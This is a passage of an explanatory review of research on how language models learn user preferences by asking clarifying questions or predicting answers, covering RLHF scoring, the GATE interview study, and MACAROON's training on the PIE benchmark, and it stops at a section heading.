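# How language models learn what users want by asking questions and predicting answers

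## Why a model has to ask or predict what a user wants

Most people who use a language model type a short request and expect a finished answer, but short requests leave things out. One of the main ways to get the missing information is preference elicitation, which means asking people what they want or having them choose between options.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) uses the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe without mentioning dietary restrictions, favourite sauces or cooking methods. Suppose this user is a vegetarian. If the model guesses, it will usually write a recipe that suits most people, and the user may end up with a bolognese. The model can instead ask a clarifying question before answering, such as "Is there anything you don't eat?", to settle what the request leaves open. Or it can predict the answer from what it already has on the person, such as an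 earlier conversation about meat-free restaurants. Researchers use the term response prediction for forecasting how a particular person would answer or react without asking them.

Guessing, asking and predicting each have drawbacks. A wrong guess takes up the user's time later. A question takes time immediately, and the answer to a poor one doesn't help the model. A prediction requires information about the user, who can't correct it without seeing it. Much of the research on asking builds on GATE, a method in which a prompted model interviews the user before doing the task.

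### Task ambiguity

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), Tamkin, Handa and colleagues say that task ambiguity arises when more than one task fits the instructions or examples a user has given. Each of their test sentences has two features that a user might care about. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. If a user labels that sentence "X" without explanation, they could be sorting sentences by animal or by place.

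A clear task can also have an unclear input, which is a different problem. For example, the task might be to say whose phone it is in the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone." The task is clear, but the sentence lacks the information needed to complete it.

Andukuri and colleagues apply the idea to differences between people. Two users can make the same request and want different things, such as a vegetarian dish and a traditional lasagna. The model can't work out which one a user wants by reading the request more carefully, because the request leaves out information that the user has.

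Simpler gaps are common even in questions that researchers use as tests. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) ran a model-based classifier over several widely used question-answering data sets, and it marked between 16% and more than 50% of the questions as underspecified. Adding a year or a place name is often enough to clarify these factual questions. Requests for recipes, travel plans or advice also depend on the user's taste.

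### Stated and revealed preferences

A preference is a comparison, so someone can prefer A to B whatever they think of either one alone. A person reports a stated preference when asked, while an observer infers a revealed preference from the person's choices. The two can differ. For example, a user may tell an assistant to keep its answers short but keep picking the longer one when shown two answers side by side.

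Economists have long argued about whether preferences are choices or the mental states behind them. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him, and the view that a preference is a psychological ranking now appears to dominate. On that view, a person's choices are evidence of their preferences but can be misleading.

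People's choices and behavior can mislead a model about what they want. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the standard training method, that the way options are visually displayed influences what people choose. People's preferences also drift, even within one session of comparing many examples. Companies sometimes infer preferences from cruder signs, such as how long a user views a page or whether the user repeats a question. A repeated question may mean that the first answer was bad, or only that the user lost it. Asking avoids some of this guesswork and can cover choices the person has never faced, but it depends on people knowing what they want and being able to put it into words.

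### How preference training works

A preference model predicts which option or response a person would prefer. In language-model training the usual kind is a reward model, which takes a request and a response and returns a single number, the score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses that score as a training signal. Lambert describes the procedure in outline:

1. A developer trains a language model until it can follow instructions.
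2. The model writes two or more responses to the same request. People compare them and mark the one they prefer, and the developer fits a reward model to a large collection of these choices.
3. The language model writes new responses and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry formula. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

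P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Say a pasta recipe with cream sauce scores 2 and one with tomato sauce scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, that a person picks the cream sauce. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%.

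Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked cream and 1.31 if they picked tomato. Choices to which the model gave a low probability therefore change the scores more.

### One person's preference and everyone's

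Suppose that 100 people compare the two recipes, and 73 choose cream and 27 choose tomato. A score gap of about 1 reproduces that split almost exactly, so the reward model describes the group very well. But the cream recipe gets the higher score every time, so training pushes the assistant towards cream for everybody, including the 27 people who chose tomato. Their choice reflects a different taste rather than a mistake that the majority could correct.

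Some preferences are nearly universal. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friendly and helpful tone. Other preferences vary with the person and the occasion. For example, an expert and a beginner who ask about the same concept may want different explanations. The survey writes a personalised reward function as r(x, y, u), where x is the request, y the response and u the user. An ordinary reward model leaves out u. Including u is hard because one person's conversations usually supply too little feedback to learn from, so researchers often pool users with similar tastes.

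Even one user's preferences can vary with the situation. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who asks the same medical question twice. She wants precise technical terms when studying for an exam, but plain language in an emergency of her own. *PrefDisco* therefore defines a separate preference profile for each combination of person and problem. The profile lists the attributes that matter in that case, the value the person wants on each, and a weight for each, with the weights adding up to 1. A response's score is the weighted sum of its grades on these attributes.

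An assistant that finds out which attributes matter to a user, but not how much, can still choose the wrong response. For example, a hypothetical patient gives empathy a weight of 0.8 and plain wording a weight of 0.2. A warm response full of jargon, graded 5 for empathy and 1 for plain wording, scores 4.2. A cold, plain response with the opposite grades scores 1.8. For a patient with the opposite weights, the cold, plain response scores higher.

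### Why preference training discourages questions

If so much depends on the individual, an assistant should often ask what the user wants, but the usual way of collecting comparisons discourages asking. Lambert notes that developers normally collect preferences only on replies to the final prompt of a conversation, so the annotator judges a reply without seeing how the conversation would continue.

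Suppose five people ask the same question about "football", three meaning the American game and two meaning soccer. A direct answer about the American game satisfies three of them. Asking "Which football do you mean?" satisfies nobody at first, but could lead to an answer that satisfies each of them one turn later. An annotator who sees only the next reply is comparing an answer with a question that hasn't led to one yet. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that judging replies this way is why models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. It proposes that annotators answer the clarifying question and read the model's next response before choosing which first reply they prefer.

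Earlier evidence from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) also supports this. The study took transcripts of emotional support, teaching and persuasion between people, and had language models write the expert's next turn from the same context. It counted follow-up questions, clarifying questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". The models' turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts' turns to contain any of these. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in about 28% of turns and GPT-3.5 in about 11%.

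To find the cause, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. Training on example answers had no clear effect, but the longer the model was trained on preferences, the less it agreed with people about where a follow-up or clarifying question belonged. In the preference data, 13.77% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones.

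That data set was synthetic, so it cannot show by itself how human annotators judge questions. But the paper also examined models trained on human feedback, and preference training reduced the three behaviours in those models too. Simply instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more questions raised its follow-up questions to 42% of turns, well above the human rate, but did little to improve their placement.

### What newer measurements show

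Logs of real use show a similar imbalance. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed conversations with OpenAI models in two large collections. The assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and the users in 6% of theirs, and users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did. Human assistants in a comparison set of task-oriented conversations also clarified only 2% of the time, but their users had to correct a misunderstanding in just 3% of turns, compared with 18% for users of the language models. The paper also built a test from real opening requests. When a request called for a clarifying or follow-up question, models of the GPT-4o generation asked one 2.22% of the time.

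Failure to notice ambiguity only partly explains why models rarely ask. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) asked ten older models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, and most correctly flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so those figures overstate how well they recognize ambiguity. When the models were given the same questions to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie attribute this gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it to training rewards. Their explanation fits the earlier results, but their experiment does not test it.

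More recent models ask more often, at least when the gap is obvious. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) removed the key reference from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open-weight models sought clarification on 33.7% of these and otherwise nearly always answered. Of the answers they attempted, 52% were wrong, and only 5.7% mentioned an assumption or the missing context. The system prompt called for accurate and concise answers, which may have made the models ask less often, but the missing reference still gave them a strong reason to ask.

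Models now differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models from late 2025 a tool for questioning the user during office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. A separate experiment on tool-use tasks suggests that this is late. Supplying a missing goal after a tenth of the work raised the success rate from 0.40 to 0.78, while supplying it after 70% brought no gain.

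Asking more often is not always better, either. In *LHAW* (2026), the benchmark from which Gulati and colleagues drew their tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any. Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that everyday assistants are also beginning to ask questions before they recommend something. The harder problem is then choosing which questions are worth the interruption. Researchers calculate this using expected information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty about the user) or value of information (the average improvement in the final result).

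Testing such choices on real people is slow and expensive, so much of the research uses substitutes. A persona is a description of a real or invented person that researchers use to predict or simulate that person's answers. A simulated user is a language model that plays the user, usually following a persona that the assistant can't see. A model judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' responses.

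PrefDisco combines all three. Li and colleagues tested 21 models on ten kinds of task. The models could question a simulated user for up to five turns, but asked 1.42 questions on average. In 29.0% of cases, the personalised response fitted the persona worse than a generic one would have. A little information about a user can evidently do harm when a model relies too heavily on it. The exact figure depends on the invented profiles and on how closely a simulated user resembles a real one, which researchers have had to test separately. Three human annotators also agreed only moderately on which attributes mattered in a sample of scenarios.

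## GATE: a prompted model interviews 388 people

GATE, short for generative active task elicitation, replaces written instructions with an interview. A language model questions a person for a few minutes, and a model then uses the transcript to predict what that person would choose. Li, Tamkin and colleagues introduced the method in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) and tested it on real people rather than simulated users. Of their 388 participants, 241 answered a model's questions. For comparison, the other 147 described their preferences in older ways, by writing a prompt or labelling articles. Li, Tamkin and colleagues published an extended version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

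The interview is meant to resolve task ambiguity. In the paper's example, someone who enjoys articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or want to improve their own serve, and an interviewer can ask which.

### The objective

In the GATE framework, a task is a function f that turns an input x into an output y. In article recommendation, x is an article and y is how much a particular user wants to read it. Recommending articles to Pat is a different task from recommending them to Avery, because f is different for each of them.

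No system can read f directly, so it has to work in two steps. An elicitation policy, the rule that decides what to ask next, interacts with the user and produces a specification s. This can be a paragraph, a set of labelled examples or an interview transcript. A predictor, written f̂(s), then uses the specification to guess the user's output for new inputs. A good policy makes the following quantity as small as possible:

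𝔼[ α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s)) ]

- C(s) is what the specification costs the user, such as the number of words typed.
- A(f, f̂(s)) is the distance between the user's own answers and the predicted ones, averaged over many inputs. Lower is better.
- α and β are weights that set how much effort and accuracy count.
- 𝔼 is an average over the people the system might serve and the specifications the policy might get from each of them.

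Suppose one policy gets 50 words from a user and leaves an average distance of 0.30, while another gets 200 words and leaves 0.25. If β is 1 and α is 0.001, the short interview totals 0.35 and the long one 0.45, so the short one is better. If α is 0.0001, the totals are 0.305 and 0.27, so the long one is better.

Li and colleagues never optimise this quantity. They set no values for α and β, and the model calculates neither term when it picks a question. They give everyone up to five minutes, to keep the demand on users roughly constant, and compare how well the predictions fit. They measure effort separately, with a questionnaire.

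### Where GATE differs from older methods

The framework sorts methods along two axes. A method is interactive if its questions can depend on earlier answers, and passive if the person supplies everything at once. It is also either example-based, if the person labels examples, or free-form, if the person can use ordinary language.

| | Example-based | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Supervised learning: the person labels a set of examples | Prompting: the person writes a description of what they want |
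| Interactive | Active learning: an algorithm keeps choosing the next example for the person to label | GATE: a model asks questions and the person replies in words |

With supervised learning and prompting, the user has to make sure that the examples or the description cover everything important. Active learning does some of that work by selecting the examples whose labels would be most informative. But it usually has to select them from a fixed pool, and a label doesn't include the user's reason for choosing it. A reader who rejects an article about the stock market may dislike finance, the newspaper that published it or long articles.

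GATE has three versions, each with a different type of question. In the first, the model invents an example, such as an article about yoga and mental health, and asks the person to label it. In the second, it asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health and wellness. In the third, it asks open questions, such as what hobbies the person has and what captivates them about those hobbies. Open questions can bring out the broadest information, but they can also be vague or hard to answer.

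These versions overlap more than the table suggests. Invented examples are close to active learning, except that the model writes the cases itself. Participants could also answer any question at any length, so even a yes-or-no question could reveal more than a yes or no. One person, asked such a question about politics and current events, replied that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes read political articles.

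GATE used GPT-4 as the interviewer, with no special training. The researchers gave it a description of the subject and the transcript so far, and told it to write the most informative question it could. Each question had to be short, free of jargon and about something new. For articles, they also told it to favor breadth over depth. GPT-4 judged what counted as informative, and no other part of the system tracked what the person might want or estimated how much an answer would narrow down the possibilities.

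In early trials, the researchers let people talk freely with the model. It sometimes repeated itself, became incoherent, or lost track of the task by following the person's latest remark. Restricting each interview to one type of question reduced these problems.

### The experiment

The researchers preregistered the study, meaning that they recorded their planned experiments and analyses in advance. They recruited English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and added people from university computer science programmes for one of the tasks. Each participant used one method on one of three subjects:

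- Articles. The test set was 16 pieces from popular online newspapers and magazines. Participants saw the source, title and a short description of each, and said whether they would like to read it.
- Moral judgements. The researchers wrote 28 short scenarios in which someone considers stealing a loaf of bread, for example because they are starving. Participants said whether the theft would be morally permissible.
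- Email addresses. Participants said whether each of 54 strings looked like a reasonably well-formatted address. The researchers wrote the strings to probe the details of a technical standard, such as special characters and length limits.

The email task is about beliefs more than wants. In the instructions, the researchers asked people for their intuitions about what an email address can look like, and people can be wrong about that in a way they can't be about which articles they enjoy. The researchers included the task because a tutor or a program may also need to find out what someone already believes.

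Each participant first spent up to five minutes answering questions, labelling examples or writing a prompt, and then judged every item in the test set. GPT-4 predicted those judgements from what the person had supplied. For moral judgements and email addresses, the comparison groups only wrote prompts. For articles, another 30 people labelled random items from a Microsoft collection of 160,000 news stories. A further 31 labelled articles chosen by active learning, in which an algorithm sorted the collection into 15 clusters and took articles from each in turn.

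The 388 participants were divided among 14 combinations of method and subject, with 19 to 31 people in each. They disagreed enough to make the questions worthwhile. The average test item had an entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as a 77 to 23 split. The scale runs from 0 bits, when everyone agrees, to 1 bit for an even split.

### How the researchers scored the predictions

For each test item, GPT-4 gave a probability that the user would answer "yes". The researchers then calculated p(correct), the probability the model gave to the user's actual answer. Suppose GPT-4 gives three articles probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and the user wants to read only the first. The scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, for an average of 0.63.

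The researchers first asked GPT-4 for yes-or-no predictions, but it tended to give the same answer to every question in a test set. They then asked for probabilities, which could show how uncertain each prediction was.

The main measure also rewards speed. The researchers cut each transcript off after every minute, had GPT-4 predict from what the person had supplied by then, and plotted the gain in p(correct) over a prediction made with no information. They then took the area under that curve. Here are two invented interviews that both start from 0.50 and end at 0.67:

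| Gain in p(correct) after | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast interview | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.655 |
| Slow interview | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.395 |

The areas come from joining the points with straight lines, starting at zero. The model learns the same amount from both interviews by the end, but the fast one scores much higher because most of its gain comes in the first minute.

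When timing the interactions, Li and colleagues subtracted the time people spent waiting for the model and extended the last score to the five-minute mark, as they explain in the 2023 version. That is reasonable for comparing questions, but it slightly favours interviews, because a real user has to wait for the model and someone writing a prompt doesn't.

More basically, p(correct) rewards overconfidence. If the evidence supports a 70% chance that a user wants an article, a model that reports 0.7 will score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one that reports 1 will average 0.70. An interview could therefore raise the score partly by making GPT-4's predictions more confident, without making them better at distinguishing the articles a person wants from the ones they don't.

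The researchers also calculated AUROC, which avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the predictions. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to an item the user accepts than to one the user rejects. GATE generally still did better, but its gains were smaller, especially for open questions, and varied much more. Fewer of the differences were statistically significant.

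### Results for each subject

The evidence for GATE is strongest for articles. All three question types gave significantly better predictions than no information, and open questions beat written prompts, random labelling and active learning. A single open answer can give the model a lot of information that a label on one article would not. One participant, asked which online communities they took part in, said they disliked generic feeds and used Reddit to fine-tune what they saw, then began to list the forums they visited.

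For moral judgements, the interviews also led to significantly better predictions than having no information about the person, but open questions only did about as well as prompts people wrote themselves. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction. It is also possible that people find it easier to write down when they would excuse a theft than to list everything they like to read.

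Open questions also beat written prompts for email addresses, but this is weak evidence in their favor because the written prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. Only invented examples did significantly better than no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted "user@domain.edu" in the test, which a model that took the written rule literally would get wrong. Invented examples avoid this problem because people judge actual addresses instead of having to recall a rule they may never have put into words.

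Most of GATE's advantage came from speed. In the predictions made at the end of the five minutes, GATE was still generally ahead, but the difference was often not statistically significant. p(correct) rose quickly during the interviews and then levelled off. This is encouraging for an everyday assistant, because few users would answer questions for five minutes to get a recipe.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on the article task with Mixtral, one of the best open models in early 2024. It performed about as well as GPT-4 at both asking questions and predicting answers, but its interviews could still go badly wrong. One person mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as a form of emergency preparedness.

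The researchers also gave the existing transcripts to GPT-4o, a newer model, to see if it predicted better. Results for articles and moral judgements held up, but those for email addresses got worse because GPT-4o followed people's mistaken answers more closely. For example, one person said that an address did not need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4 had predicted this, but GPT-4o had predicted a rejection.

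### How much effort the interviews took

After the five minutes, participants rated how mentally demanding the exercise had been, from 1 (very little) to 7 (very high). They generally found the interviews no harder than writing a prompt, and often easier. The reduction in effort was clearest for labelling examples and answering yes-or-no questions. The wording of the rating question differed slightly between groups, with some people rating "writing your answer" and others "interacting with the chatbot".

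Open questions were thus the most informative type overall but not the easiest to answer, and α and β are meant to settle this kind of trade-off. A designer who cares a lot about effort might prefer yes-or-no questions. In the 2023 analysis, yes-or-no questions improved on written prompts for all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish a significant difference for moral judgements.

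Participants who wrote prompts also tended to overestimate how much they had covered. For articles, their average rating of their coverage fell from 5.3 out of 7 before the test to 3.9 after they saw the test items. For moral judgements, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8. People don't notice what they have left out until they see a concrete case, which is one reason to let a model ask questions. Participants reported that the interviews raised points they hadn't considered, more so for bread theft and email addresses than for articles.

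### Whether the interview changed people's answers

If questions raise new considerations, they might also change what people want. A model could then appear to predict someone well because its interview had pushed that person towards predictable answers. To check for this, the researchers plotted the share of people who answered "yes" to each test item, comparing those who had been interviewed with those who had written a prompt. The shares were generally similar, and they concluded that the interviews had not shifted people's preferences.

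That is good evidence against a large shift in one direction, but it can't rule out changes in individuals' answers. If an interview changed five people's answers from "yes" to "no" and five others' from "no" to "yes", the share would stay the same. The groups were also small. Only 30 people wrote prompts about articles, and if half of them said "yes" to an item, that share would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The people who wrote prompts had also just spent up to five minutes thinking about the subject, so their answers can't show how someone would have answered with no preparation. Testing for individual changes would require asking the same people before and after the interview.

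The interviews could also have affected the scores because participants could look back at their transcript while judging the test items. Anyone who tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers would have been easier to predict. The researchers told participants to follow their intuition if it conflicted with those answers, but couldn't check whether they did.

### Limits of the evidence and later work

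Sixteen articles are few enough for every participant to judge, but they represent little of what anyone reads. The bread scenarios cover one narrow moral question, and the researchers call that task very simplistic. All the participants spoke English and lived in the United States. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 conducted the main interviews, and today's models far surpass it. A stronger model might ask better questions, but it might also infer more from a written prompt, so GATE's advantage could now be larger or smaller.

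The experiment also tested only how well the model predicted yes-or-no answers, not how well it could write something for the person it had interviewed. Knowing that someone is a vegetarian who hates mushrooms helps with writing them a recipe, but it doesn't guarantee a good one.

Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could replace the participants by answering as invented personas. The question types that worked best on the personas generally worked best on people too for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. A prompt such as "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics" evidently leaves out much of how a person decides when stealing bread is acceptable.

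The paper ends by calling for methods that combine free-form questions with an explicit measure of the model's uncertainty. One such method is OPEN, which all four of GATE's authors helped develop. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tested it against GATE's open questions, which some users found repetitive. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) compared plain prompting with choosing the question that has the highest expected information gain. In the guessing game 20 Questions, choosing by information gain raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points, although a language model supplied the answers. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that also subtracts a penalty for asking, which is close to the trade-off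 that GATE defined but never optimised. STaR-GATE (Andukuri and colleagues) instead trained the interviewer by rewarding it for useful questions.

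## MACAROON and ALOE: models trained to ask before they answer

GATE's interviewer asked questions because it was prompted to. Everyday users rarely give that instruction, so an assistant has to recognise when a request leaves something unclear. MACAROON and ALOE, two 2024 projects with the same first author, tried to train models to do this. MACAROON trains a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to question or correct the user before answering. ALOE trains text-only models to pick up a user's preferences during a conversation and adjust to them. Language models wrote nearly all the training data for both projects and did most of the scoring, which makes the methods cheap but the results harder to interpret.

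### The PIE benchmark

Wu, Fung and colleagues (2024), in *MACAROON*, first built a test called PIE, short for proactive engagement evaluation. It has 853 questions, each about a photograph, and a plain answer never earns full marks on any of them. Invalid questions call for a refusal or a correction. Ambiguous questions call for a clarifying question. A model could answer the personalizable questions straight away, but it would answer them better if it knew more about the user. These three tiers divide into six types:

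| Tier | Type | Questions | Example | Response wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Unanswerable | 156 | What is the brown cow's name? | Explain that the picture doesn't show this |
| Invalid | False premise | 223 | What colour is the cat? (The picture shows only a dog.) | Correct the mistake |
| Ambiguous | Subject ambiguity | 108 | Is the man wearing a tie? (There are two men.) | Ask which man |
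| Ambiguous | Subjective interpretation | 132 | Which painting is the best? | Ask what counts as good |
| Ambiguous | Unclear user background | 134 | Is the car the same colour as mine? | Ask about the user's car |
| Personalizable | Latent preferences | 100 | Which cars would cope with this weather? | Ask about budget, size and so on |

Only the 100 personalizable questions are mainly about what the user wants. The 379 invalid ones, 44% of the total, don't need a clarifying question.

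The photographs came from GQA, an existing collection of pictures with questions. GPT-4o wrote five questions for each picture and chose the one most likely to need a clarification, a refusal or a correction. This produced about 9,800 candidates, and human annotators kept only those that fitted their question type and met a written standard. GPT-4o struggled to write good preference questions, so people wrote all 100 of those.

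The align rate for each type of question is the average score of the model's responses. A response scores 1 if it does what the type calls for and 0 if it doesn't. On ambiguous questions, a response scores 0.5 if it covers several readings instead of asking which one is meant. Suppose a model gets ten questions about "the man" in pictures of two men. It asks which man in four responses, describes both men in two and picks one man in four. Its align rate is (4 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5.

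The half mark is debatable. If someone asks whether the man is wearing a tie, "The one on the left is, the one on the right isn't" answers the question without another turn. Wu and colleagues prefer a clarifying question because they think it is closer to how people talk, so PIE partly measures agreement with that view.

The aggregate align rate is a single figure, calculated by averaging within each tier and then across the three tiers, so the 100 preference questions together count as much as the 379 invalid ones.

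### How MACAROON works

Asking people to write thousands of good and bad responses would be expensive. MACAROON instead has people write general criteria and leaves the responses to the model:

1. For each of the six types, people write a description and two sets of criteria, one for good behaviour and one for bad. For subject ambiguity, a good response asks which person or object the user means. A bad one picks a person or object at random and answers.
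2. GPT-4o generates new questions of all six types, including preference questions this time.
3. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, responds to each question twice, once following the good criteria and once following the bad ones. Wu and colleagues call this self-imagination.
4. The researchers put the word "good" before each question when they pair it with the good response, and "bad" when they pair it with the bad response. They then train LLaVA on both.
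5. When people use the trained model, the system adds "good" to every question.

The third step works only because LLaVA can already write a clarifying question when its prompt explains what to do and gives an example. The trained model gets no such instructions or example, so it has to recognise from the picture and the question which kind of response fits. The idea extends Constitutional AI, in which a model produces its own training data by following written principles.

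For a question q with a good response r⁺ and a bad response r⁻, training makes the following sum as large as possible over the whole data set:

log P(r⁺ | "good", q) + log P(r⁻ | "bad", q)

Each P is the probability the model gives the response after seeing the label and the question. If the model gives "Which man do you mean?" a probability of 0.05 after "good" and "Yes, he is wearing a tie" a probability of 0.60 after "bad", the two logarithms are −3.00 and −0.51, which add up to −3.51. Raising the first probability to 0.50 would lift the total to −1.20, while raising the second to 1 would lift it only to −3.00. Training therefore changes the model most where the response it should give has the lowest probability. Real responses are longer and have much smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.

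The paper calls this conditional reinforcement learning. In practice it is close to ordinary training on example text, with a label in front of each example. The model also learns bad responses, but links them to the word "bad". After the word "good", bad responses become rarer because good ones take up more of the available probability, although the formula doesn't directly penalise the bad ones.

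Wu and colleagues used labels instead of a more common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They did so because they also wanted to preserve LLaVA's general ability to answer questions about pictures, and the data sets for that usually have only one good response per question. DPO can't use unpaired responses, but training with labels can. The final training set had 25,000 pairs, which made 50,000 labelled examples, and over 75,000 general samples.

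### Results on PIE

The researchers compared MACAROON with LLaVA and four other open models. These are the align rates for LLaVA, for Qwen-VL, which had the next-best aggregate, and for MACAROON:

| Type | LLaVA | Qwen-VL | MACAROON |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Unanswerable | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Unclear user background | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Subject ambiguity | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
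| Subjective interpretation | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| Latent preferences | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Published aggregate | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

LLaVA already handled more than half of the invalid questions correctly. But it almost never asked which person the user meant or what the user would like, and training made one of the largest differences on the types of questions that call for this.

The published aggregates for LLaVA and MACAROON don't seem to use the same formula. The mean of LLaVA's three tier averages (0.605, 0.20 and 0.03) is 0.28, as published, but the mean of MACAROON's (0.955, 0.81 and 0.71) is 0.825, not the published 0.84. A plain average over the six types gives 0.84 for MACAROON but 0.31 for LLaVA. A consistent comparison is therefore 0.28 against about 0.83, or 0.31 against 0.84. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion that training changed LLaVA's behaviour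 a great deal.

The change lowered the model's performance on general tests. On AI2D, a test about diagrams, LLaVA scored 69.0 and MACAROON 63.3. On SEED-Bench, a broad test of image understanding, LLaVA scored 72.4 and MACAROON 68.2. On a third test, MME, MACAROON did slightly worse in perception and about the same in reasoning. Wu and colleagues describe its general performance as comparable, and it ranked second of the six models on both AI2D and SEED-Bench, but drops of four to six points are noticeable.

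### Which parts of the training mattered

To find out whether the labels were necessary, the researchers trained LLaVA on the same material in three other ways. One version learned from the good responses alone. Another learned from short conversations in which the model gives a bad response, receives a correction and then gives the good response. The third used DPO on the pairs and ordinary training on the general samples. Their aggregate scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.79, compared with 0.84 for MACAROON.

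How the data is used in training can evidently make a large difference, since the weakest version barely improved on untrained LLaVA. But the best alternative came within 0.05 of MACAROON, so the evidence for the labels in particular is modest. It would also be useful to test untrained LLaVA with the good criteria in its prompt. If that also scored well, a developer could get much of the benefit without any training.

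The researchers also kept the general samples and varied the share of self-imagined data they added, from 20% to 100%. Scores generally rose with the share, but not evenly. For subject ambiguity, the align rate was below 0.1 with 60% of the data and about 0.6 with 80%. The paper calls this an emergent phase without explaining it. This may be because the general samples contain many questions about "the man" or "the car" with direct answers, and the model needs many examples to learn when not to answer directly.

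### How much the PIE results prove

PIE has no clear questions that call for a direct answer, so it can't detect a model that questions users who have already said enough. If a user asked "Is the man wearing a tie?" about a photograph of one man, such a model might reply "Which man do you mean?", which would be irritating. The general tests offer some reassurance, because a model that answered every clear question with another question would do badly on them. However, they mostly provide a fixed set of answers to choose from, which makes it easier for a model to tell that it should answer.

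The number of questions doesn't affect the PIE score either. In the paper's main example, a user shares a picture of a living room and asks for help choosing a chair. MACAROON responds with a list of questions about budget, type of chair and design, but one question would have earned the same score. Unlike the GATE framework, PIE has no penalty for the user's effort.

Training and test questions also came from the same GPT-4o procedure, apart from the 100 that people wrote. The criteria for good responses closely match the scoring instructions. For subject ambiguity, LLaVA's training prompt included an instruction to ask which subject the question referred to, and GPT-4o's scoring prompt included an instruction to check whether the response had asked that. The results therefore show that the model learned six rules and could apply them to new pictures, but they are much weaker evidence that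 it would notice other kinds of gaps. The hand-written preference questions come closest to an independent test. MACAROON's lowest score was on these questions, but at 0.71 it was still far above LLaVA's 0.03.

GPT-4o's scoring was fairly accurate. When the researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand, they disagreed with nine. Errors at that rate couldn't produce a rise from 0.28 to 0.83, but they could affect the 0.05 gap between MACAROON and the best alternative training method.

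A final experiment tested whether asking led to better answers. When MACAROON asked a question, GPT-4o played the user and supplied the missing information, and MACAROON then wrote a second response. GPT-4o compared this with each rival model's immediate response and chose the one that better suited the user's stated needs. MACAROON won between 84% and 98.7% of the comparisons, depending on the rival, but the comparison was uneven because the rivals had answered without the missing information.

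In the living-room case, MACAROON would have the user's budget of $200 to $300 and preference for modern, neutral furniture, while LLaVA would not. MACAROON's more suitable advice is therefore unsurprising. The experiment confirms that the information was useful, but it can't show that MACAROON asked good questions or used the answers better than another model would. Testing those claims would require giving every model the same information before its final response and comparing MACAROON's questions with a simple "Tell me more about what you want."

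### Training a model to leave clear questions alone

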